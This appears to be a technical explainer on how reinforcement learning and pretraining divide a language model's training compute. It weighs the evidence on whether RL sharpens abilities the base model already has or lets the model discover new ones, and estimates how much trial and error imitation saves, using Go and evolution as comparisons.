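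Cursor's models show how far computation can shift from pretraining to later training in a specialised system. Digital Applied, a company blog, reports that Composer 1.5's post-training used more computation than the pretraining of its base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's launch graphic put the company's own training at about 85% of the total, according to Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. Both figures are second-hand, and the 85% includes continued pretraining, in which the model learned to predict more code, as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model pretrained by another company, and specialised it in programming. A general-purpose model may need a different balance, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* does not give one.

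Small-scale experiments suggest that the best share of computation for reinforcement learning may grow with the size of the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to many training runs to find how to divide a fixed amount of computation. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. DeepSeek-V3-Base is about a thousand times larger than the larger of these, so the trend can't be extended to it with any confidence.

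Human text can remain useful even as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then put them through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Better prediction thus gave reinforcement learning a better start, but with only three copies and a fixed length of training, the experiment doesn't show that the advantage would last.

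Developers have also continued to expand pretraining. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, about three times as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base. Cursor, which built its Composer 2 models on another company's base model, is now working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model "from scratch", using ten times as much total computation.

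## Does reinforcement learning give a model abilities that its human text did not?

In most published tests, reinforcement learning makes a language model more reliable at problems that its base model could already solve occasionally. In a few experiments, the trained model solves problems that its base model failed in a thousand attempts. A higher score could result from either change. R1-Zero's AIME score, for example, may have risen because the model learned to solve new problems or because it became more consistent at problems it already solved occasionally.

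Reinforcement learning may only reduce the number of attempts a model needs to solve problems that its base model could already solve. Researchers often call this *sharpening*. If sharpening explains all of the improvement, the base model's training text limits which problems the trained model can solve. The alternative is *discovery*, in which practice builds abilities that the base model lacked.

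### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual test compares the two models after many attempts at each problem. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the base model should catch up with the trained model as the number of attempts, *k*, grows. Some gap should remain if reinforcement learning leads the model to discover new solutions.

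The base model can overtake the trained model when both get many attempts at each problem. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves six of them 80% of the time and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48% of the problems on average and the base model solves 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all ten and the trained model solves six.

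To reduce the effect of chance, researchers usually draw more answers than they need. If *c* of *n* answers are correct, they calculate how often a random selection of *k* would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

Lucky guesses seriously weaken this test in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 7 of the 30 problems with 256 attempts at each, and about 19 with 1,024. Programming is a better test, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of test cases.

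In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a widely cited comparison, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the models' reasoning to check whether correct answers were guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning. On the hardest AIME problems it solved, the reasoning was valid in five of six cases, and a seventh was too unclear to judge.

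Even a careful reader of a model's solutions can miss a right answer reached by luck. One of the AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about the belongings of 900 residents of a town. The model's method is sound, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

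The choice of *k*, the number of attempts, is another difficulty. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any text. The claim that a base model "could already" solve a problem therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts. Failing 1,024 times in a row also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, only that its success rate is probably below 0.3%.

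### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues took base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them to versions that other projects had trained by reinforcement learning. Both models in each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

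The trained models solved almost nothing that the base models could not. With many attempts, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Guessing could explain some of the base model's lead there, but the researchers found the same pattern in programming. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

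Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining both helps and restricts the model. A model needs what it learned in pretraining to find any rewarded answer. But an answer that departs from its pretrained behaviour is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does. This did not happen with AlphaGo Zero because it had no pretraining.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on answers from the stronger model R1 beat its base model at every value of *k*, so it had learned to solve new problems as well as to solve familiar ones more reliably. This shows that the small model could learn more than it had through its own reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether R1's methods came from its much larger base model or from its own reinforcement learning.

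Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. However, they had chosen these problems because the base model failed a single attempt in which it always picked the most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, it was already right 23.5% of the time. The result shows how misleading one attempt can be, but it is weak evidence about problems that are really hard for the base model.

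Du and colleagues also found that much of the early improvement was in presentation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into recognisable features, to study another small Qwen model. Reinforcement learning had mainly strengthened features connected with formatting, such as breaks between steps. When they strengthened the same features in the base model by hand, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model.

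Training for 2,000 more steps did improve the reasoning. The share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short experiment could therefore miss part of what reinforcement learning adds.

### How much depends on the opening words

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a base model can already do, a much smaller change might have a similar effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay". The model's accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B rose from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma.

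The researchers found these openings without using the correct answers. They listed 20 openings the model was already likely to write, then picked the one after which its sampled answers agreed with one another most often. Reinforcement learning favoured the same openings, raising the probability of the chosen one from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

Olmo learned from its training data to associate "Okay" with reasoning. The word opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected material. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller mixture of this data and repeated the training. When they made the model start its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% without the replacement.

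Because some of this data is synthetic, a base model's abilities may come from another model that had already been through reinforcement learning, rather than from human text. Comparing a base model with the version trained further with reinforcement learning therefore measures what that last stage added, but not what human text contributed.

On harder problems, the opening explained less of the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. They had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was about 4% of the time.

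| How the answer was produced | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, plus the base model's own preferred token wherever the two differed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the two differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed opening alone recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and all the borrowed tokens recovered 90.5%. Rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same benefit, so the trained model had learned where particular choices were useful. The borrowed tokens were few, but they changed everything the base model wrote next and nearly doubled the average length of its answers.

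Wang and colleagues also used an AIME test, on which the opening brought Qwen3-14B up to the level of its trained version. This does not necessarily conflict with the 35%, because the two teams used different model sizes, practice problems and length limits. How much a fixed opening can recover depends on what the particular training run added.

### Losing less common solutions

Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose solutions. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by a common method in eight of 16 attempts and by a rare method in one. Each correct answer gets the same reward, so training reinforces the common method eight times as often. As the common method becomes more frequent, the rare one stops appearing in the samples, so training no longer reinforces it. The model then does worse on any problem that only the rare method can solve.

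Yue and colleagues followed this loss through a training run on olympiad-level problems. The table shows results on similar problems that the model had not practised:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. The researchers also made the trained model choose its words more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's by a standard measure. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both had many attempts, because random variation in wording doesn't restore a method that the trained model has almost stopped using.

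In Qwen3-4B, 16 answers from the trained model had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 from the base model. A similar loss of variety may have made the first AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning network a worse guide for its search.

A system can keep most of the accuracy gained from training while preserving more of the base model's variety. In the token-borrowing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the combined system was almost as accurate as the trained model on one attempt. Within 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The combined system had to run both models at every step, so it is a diagnostic tool rather than a practical solution.

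### The habits a base model needs

The same reinforcement learning can help one base model far more than another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similar, low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

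The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already used all four more often than Llama, and its score improved as it checked and backtracked more. Llama hardly did either during training.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of them written by another language model, then applied reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen, and did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. But when the examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, Llama's final score stayed at about 30–35%. The examples therefore helped by showing Llama a way to search for an answer, rather than by supplying correct answers or simply getting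 it to write more.

Llama could also learn the habits from more general text. The researchers selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviours and used a language model to rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen. It benefited little from a matching set of pages without the behaviours. Checking and backtracking are uncommon even in mathematical text, as DeepSeek had argued.

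These results explain some of the disagreement about R1-Zero's "aha moment". Yue and colleagues found that a base model with no reinforcement learning sometimes identifies a result as impossible and starts again. Training can make that behaviour routine when it leads to rewards. But Gandhi and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove that a model must have the habit before training, because their runs were short and a rare habit might emerge in a longer run or a larger model.

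### Evidence for new abilities

*ProRL* (2025) was an early argument that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), it argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can make some problems solvable that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. But with an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether a method was missing from the pretraining data or merely rare. Two later studies avoided this difficulty by generating their own pretraining data.

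Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems that each needed 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

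On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as sharpening predicts. On harder problems, the result depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less.

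The same study tested whether the model could transfer its skills to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. The pretraining data included the second setting only in simple problems with two operations. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skills. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with as many as 20 operations, even though pretraining had included no long solutions there.

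Abdulsalam and colleagues used an even simpler world of 20 symbols and rules for replacing one symbol with a string of others. They pretrained a small model on sequences of single replacements in either direction. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol, and it earned a reward only for reaching the right symbol in the required format. Its answer could be at most 256 tokens long, which was too short to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

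The researchers divided 80 test problems into five levels of difficulty. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of the problems in the easiest level and none in the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems in the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into a single step. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts had never appeared as single steps in pretraining, and they became more common than ordinary steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

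Repeatedly fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers was less effective than reinforcement learning. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules. A correct answer can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and fine-tuning on that answer reinforces the step. Reinforcement learning also used the failed answers, so it could discourage steps that were more common in failures than in successes.

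The model learned shortcuts through practice, but it did so readily only if pretraining had often shown several reductions in a row. In another run, the researchers made such sequences less common while keeping the total number of reductions the same, and the model developed far fewer shortcuts.

With a higher length limit, the base model might have solved some of the harder problems one rule at a time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning built valid procedures that the base model practically never used, but it does not show that the base model could never solve the problems.

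A second test suggests that such procedures can be general. Abdulsalam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits, after teaching it the individual steps with examples. At four levels where those steps would not fit within the limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts.

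The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required. It simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which is valid because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. It applied this shortcut correctly in seven of nine test circuits. A pretrained Qwen model has probably seen similar logic in other notation, so this case is better evidence that the model learned a usable new procedure than that it found a wholly new idea.

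### Practice just beyond the model's reach

For ordinary mathematics, the largest reported gain at high *k* among these studies comes from adding some imitation. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) started from the fact that a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. They sampled each model up to 256 times per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this process three times.

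Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After training with this method, the models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance, because a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of 256 attempts and miss it in the next.

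The teacher's solutions make it impossible to credit the improvement to reinforcement learning alone. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models had already been trained on a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of them. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the test's length limit or answer format may also have lowered the starting score. If so, some of the improvement would not be in mathematics.

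The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three benchmarks (from 23.3% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, for example). But it lowered the Llama model's pass@256 on all three (from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH, for example). Reinforcement learning therefore often narrows the range of solutions a model produces, but not always.

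### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if a model can produce new solutions by becoming more reliable at individual steps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete all ten in about one attempt in 170,000. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it will complete the solution in about 60% of attempts. An ordinary test of the base model would include too few attempts to show a complete solution, even though the model could already do every step.

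This also explains why the difficulty of the practice problems matters. The same base model would solve a three-step problem 2.7% of the time, often enough to earn some rewards, but it would earn almost none on a set of ten-step problems. Training on problems it already solves reliably would change it little. In the arithmetic experiment by Zhang and colleagues, practice worked best on problems between these extremes.

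Many of the tests whose results suggest that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities left little room for new ones to appear. The 7-billion-parameter base model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 96.2% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning could hardly raise that figure. But this can't explain all their results, because the same model failed to solve almost a third of the olympiad-level problems, and training on similar problems still reduced the number it could solve.

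Longer training alone doesn't settle the disagreement either. The shortcuts in the symbol experiment took thousands of rounds to become common, and R1-Zero began using "wait" regularly only after about 8,000 steps. Yue and colleagues stopped at 450 steps, though the amount of practice in a step varies between studies. But pass@256 was falling steadily in their run, and more of the same training might have lowered it further. Extra training is most likely to help if the practice problems become harder as the model improves.

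Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The best evidence at a larger scale comes from *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. The paper reports an early discovery phase, when pass@1024 rose, and a longer sharpening phase, when pass@1024 levelled off but pass@1 kept climbing. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model solved 84.2% of the 2026 AIME, compared with 65.3% for a model about a tenth of its size.

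The early rise suggests that large models, unlike Yue and colleagues' smaller one, don't lose solutions from the start. But some of the rise may not come from new reasoning, because the model was also learning the answer format and how to write much longer answers at that stage, and Du and colleagues found that improvements of this kind come first. Tang and colleagues describe the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which suggests abilities that the base model had but rarely used. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 went beyond existing human text, but the proofs don't show how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining or search.

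### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need a large base model whose pretraining data is public and contains no output from reasoning models. The test problems would need answers that are hard to guess, such as proofs that Lean can check. The base model would get the best available prompt, the same length limit as the trained model, and as much computation for repeated attempts as reinforcement learning had used. A thousand attempts would be too few, since R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training and could have learned from successes far rarer than one in a thousand.

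Reinforcement learning would have added an ability, in every practical sense, if the base model solved none of a set of problems that the trained model solved regularly. If the base model solved nearly all of them, sharpening would be enough to explain the difference. Researchers could then remove particular kinds of text from pretraining and repeat the experiment to find out which human examples the ability depended on.

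Each existing study meets only some of these conditions. The two with fully controlled pretraining used tiny models and artificial problems. Olmo-3-7B is larger and has public training data, but that data includes synthetic reasoning. Ring-Zero is large enough, but it was tested on final answers, which a model can get right by luck.

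## How much trial and error does imitation save?

Imitation saves the most trial and error when a task gives no reward until many steps are right. Random guessing can then take longer than the age of the universe to succeed once, while a system first trained by imitation can succeed within a few dozen attempts. When every correct step earns a reward, even random guessing can succeed, and imitation only makes learning faster.

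### Waiting for the first success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and let *E* be the average number of attempts needed for the first success. The first attempt counts as one. With probability 1 − *p* it fails and the wait starts again, so:

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*

If an attempt has *n* steps and each step is right with probability *q*, the whole attempt succeeds with probability *p* = *q*ⁿ. The first success takes (1/*q*)ⁿ attempts on average, a number that grows exponentially with *n*.

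Suppose a question has only one correct answer, which is 20 tokens long. A model that guesses at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gets each token right once in 100,000 tries, so it needs about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. An imitator that gets each token right with probability 0.8 succeeds in 0.8²⁰, or 1.15%, of its attempts and needs about 87. If it trains on groups of 16 answers, as R1-Zero did, each group has a 17% chance of containing a correct answer, which gives the model something to learn from.

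Now suppose the model earns a reward as soon as it gets a token right, and can keep that token and move on to the next. Random guessing takes about 100,000 tries per token, or 2 million in all, which is easy for a computer.

| Starting policy | Reward only for the whole answer | Reward for each correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10¹⁰⁰ complete answers | 2 million single tokens |
| Imitator, 80% right per token | 87 complete answers | 25 single tokens |

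The amount of trial and error that imitation saves depends on how often the task gives feedback and how good the imitator is. In Go, even random self-play gave useful feedback, because one side always won.

If a wrong answer earns no reward and gives no hint about the right one, a cleverer search can't do much better than random guessing. Each failure rules out only one of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so even a search that never repeated an answer would have to try half of them on average. Any method that needs far fewer tries must use some structure in the problem, such as partial rewards or knowledge of which answers are plausible.

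Real questions usually have many correct answers, and *p* is their total probability. Even if a million different 20-token answers were correct, random guessing would still take about 10⁹⁴ attempts.

Long answers are difficult for imitators too. For an answer of 200 tokens instead of 20, an imitator that gets each token right 80% of the time would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts, while one with 99% accuracy per token would need about seven. So a small improvement in imitation can make a long task learnable.

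### What a demonstration tells the model

The 1/*p* rule describes the wait for a reward, but failed attempts also carry a little information. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, host Dwarkesh Patel compares this information with what a demonstration provides, using the example of an untrained model completing "The sky is". A demonstration gives the model the word "blue" immediately. With reinforcement learning, the model would try unrelated words and learn only that each was wrong.

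If the model gives the right token a probability *p*, the demonstration provides −log₂ *p* bits of information. A single attempt, marked right or wrong, provides on average:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If the model guesses at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a demonstration provides 16.6 bits, roughly 90,000 times the 0.00018 or so bits from an attempt. When *p* reaches 50%, both provide one bit. Above that, an attempt provides more than a demonstration on this measure, because the model already expects the demonstrated answer.

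This comparison supports the usual order of training, with imitation first, then reinforcement learning once the model succeeds fairly often. But it counts every bit as equally useful. A demonstration can contain details that don't matter, such as one writer's choice of words, while a reward measures whether the answer works.

Patel also points out that rewards become scarcer as tasks get longer. A programming agent that works for two days before anyone tests its program gets one score for all that computation. AlphaGo Zero largely avoided this problem because its search gave feedback on every move.

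### Coverage by the starting policy

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, developed a more general version of the 1/*p* argument. They measure how well a base model "covers" good answers with a coverage coefficient:

*C* = the largest value of π\*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)

Here π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the base model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and π\* is the best policy that training could reach. In the 20-token example, a policy that always gave the right answer would be 87 times as likely to give it as the imitator is, so *C* is 87. For the random guesser, *C* is 10¹⁰⁰.

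Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm must draw at least on the order of min(*C*, exp(*R*/β)) answers from the model, where *R* is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty keeps the best policy from making any answer more than exp(*R*/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000. A very rare answer is no easier to find because of this limit, since under so strong a penalty even the best policy would leave the answer rare.

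An algorithm can keep the number of *scored* answers low without good coverage. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 50 known features of an answer. An algorithm could work out the weights from a modest number of scores by choosing answers that differ in informative ways. It could then predict the reward of any answer, but would still have to search an enormous number of possibilities for the best one. The distinction between scoring and searching matters when scoring takes a lot of time or money, for example when it requires a human expert or a slow proof checker. Common methods instead sample from the current policy until an answer succeeds, so they need many scores as well as a lot of computation.

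These results rest on the strong assumption that training adjusts only how a policy weighs a fixed set of features, much like training only the last layer of a language model. They also assume that the algorithm can find candidate answers only by sampling from the model. The lower bound describes the worst case, so a particular task may have structure that makes it easier. The theory supports the claim that a poor starting policy can make learning impractical, but it doesn't show that any particular task, such as mathematics, needs human text.

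With further assumptions, Foster and colleagues found a faster algorithm that explores an answer step by step. Its running time depends on how well the base model covers each token rather than the whole answer. In the example, the imitator's coefficient is 87 for the whole answer but 1.25 for a single token, and the random guesser's falls from 10¹⁰⁰ to 100,000. Exploring in steps therefore brings much of the same benefit as rewarding each step.

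### How rare can good examples be?

A base model doesn't have to imitate good solutions most of the time. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied base models whose training data contains only a few good solutions. Their main task was parity, in which a model multiplies a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. Some training examples showed the running product after every number, and the rest gave only the final answer.

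The model learned easily from the long examples because each step involved one multiplication. The short ones were very hard because it had to work out the whole product at once, and it learned to guess. When a quarter of the examples were long, the trained model wrote long, correct answers a quarter of the time and short guesses otherwise. If it always chose its most likely next token, it gave only short answers and did no better than chance. With lists of 50 numbers, this was still true after nearly 13 million examples.

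Reinforcement learning solved the problem almost immediately. In the simplest version, the model trains on its own correct answers. Long answers are always correct and short guesses are correct half the time, so each round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones. If *p* is the share of long answers, the next round's share is:

2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Once this share passes one third, the model gives long answers even when it always chooses the most likely token. One round raises the share from 25% to 40%. Passing one third takes six rounds from a starting share of 1%, and 19 from one in a million. Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified setting that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the starting share.

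Each round still has to include some long answers. One of their experiments sampled 3,200 answers per round, which would include about 32 long ones if 1% of answers were long, but probably none if only one in a million were. Rarer long examples require larger rounds, so the number of answers needed per round again grows in proportion to 1/*p*. The proof accounts for this and shows that total training remains manageable, provided long examples don't become exponentially rare as the lists get longer.

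The same method worked when small models learned to multiply two numbers. When the numbers had five digits and 10% or 25% of the data contained worked solutions, accuracy rose from almost zero to 100% when the model always chose its most likely next token. But with seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in 10% of the data, the model didn't learn the long method during pretraining in any of three runs. Reinforcement learning then failed too, because good examples in the data aren't enough if the model hasn't learned to reproduce them.

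Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the data already contains correct demonstrations of the task. Their results explain how reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior reliable, as it did with self-checking in R1-Zero, but not how a model would find a method that no one had demonstrated.

### The price of doing without human games

Go is the best place to measure how much trial and error imitation saves, because DeepMind trained the same network both by imitating human games and by self-play. The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give the total computation, but its settings allow an estimate. The larger network had 40 blocks, each with two layers of about 590,000 weights, and applied every layer at 361 points on the board. At one multiplication and one addition per weight for each point, evaluating a position took about 34 billion operations. With 1,600 evaluations per move, 150 moves per game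 and 29 million games, self-play took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. This is close to the 3 × 10²³ that Patel gives in the interview with Jang.

Almost all of that computation went into playing games. Silver and colleagues updated the larger network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time. Learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it, so the updates add about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.3% of the computation used for self-play. Imitation needs only the updates, because people have already played the games.

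In the three-day run, which used a network half as deep, self-play took about 2 × 10²² operations and updating the network took about 7 × 10¹⁹. The program caught up with the one trained on human games after about 20 hours. If self-play ran at a steady pace, it had used about 6 × 10²¹ operations by then. If the imitation network received as many updates over its 72 hours of training as the self-taught one did, reaching the same level without human games took roughly 80 times as much computation. The ratio could be higher, because the imitation network may have stopped improving well before the end.

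A factor of 80 is large, but the catching-up phase used only about 2% as much computation as the whole 40-day run. This helps explain why human games seemed so valuable early in training but made so little difference to the strongest programs.

Totals for the different versions of AlphaGo are less useful for measuring what imitation saved:

| Program | Human games | Estimated training computation | Elo rating |
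|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | About 10²⁰ operations | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | More than 10²³ | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | About 3 × 10²³ | 5,185 |

The figure for AlphaGo Fan comes from the same kind of calculation, using its published training settings. The figure for Master comes from the research group Epoch AI, which lists it among the first models to pass 10²³ operations. Language models reached that level two years later.

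AlphaGo Zero used about 3,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo Fan, but dropping human games was only one of the changes. AlphaGo Zero also used a network that needed about 12 times as many operations for each position, trained for much longer, and became far stronger. Master is a closer comparison, and it also used more than 10²³ operations, even though it started from human games. However, the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't report how long Master trained or how many games it played, so its total is uncertain.

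The numbers of chips reported for each version can also mislead, because they describe what the programs used to play matches, not to train.

Compute estimates for similar programs can differ enormously. In a separate table, Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations for AlphaZero, although it used 5,000 TPUs for self-play. That is close to the number of operations used for the updates alone in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, so the figure probably leaves out the self-play games.

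Better methods can also reduce the computation needed to train a strong Go program without human games. Jang says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that KataGo cut it by a factor of 40. Jang also suggests starting with random games on a 9 × 9 board, where 50,000 games are enough to learn to judge positions fairly well, and then moving to the full board.

Jang's final training run cost only about $3,000, but it used another program, KataGo, as a training opponent, and KataGo had already done much of the search. Jang still recommends that anyone building a Go program today have it learn from expert games first, because this quickly gives accurate evaluations.

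### The comparison with evolution

Evolution is the only known example of reaching general intelligence without starting from demonstrations. Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it used in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at a typical moment, most as simple as a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations per second. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁴¹ operations.

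By comparison, Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations from birth to age 32. By these estimates, evolution used 10¹⁷ times as much computation to produce the human brain as one brain uses to grow up and learn. People also learn from parents, teachers and books, so even the learning covered by the smaller figure depends on what others have already found.

Human text may let a language model skip much of this search. A textbook proof can be the result of centuries of failed attempts by people whose ability to reason had itself evolved. The model can learn from the proof without repeating those attempts. DeepSeek-V3-Base used at most about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining, assuming six operations per parameter per token, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Cotra's estimate for evolution is more than a thousand trillion times larger.

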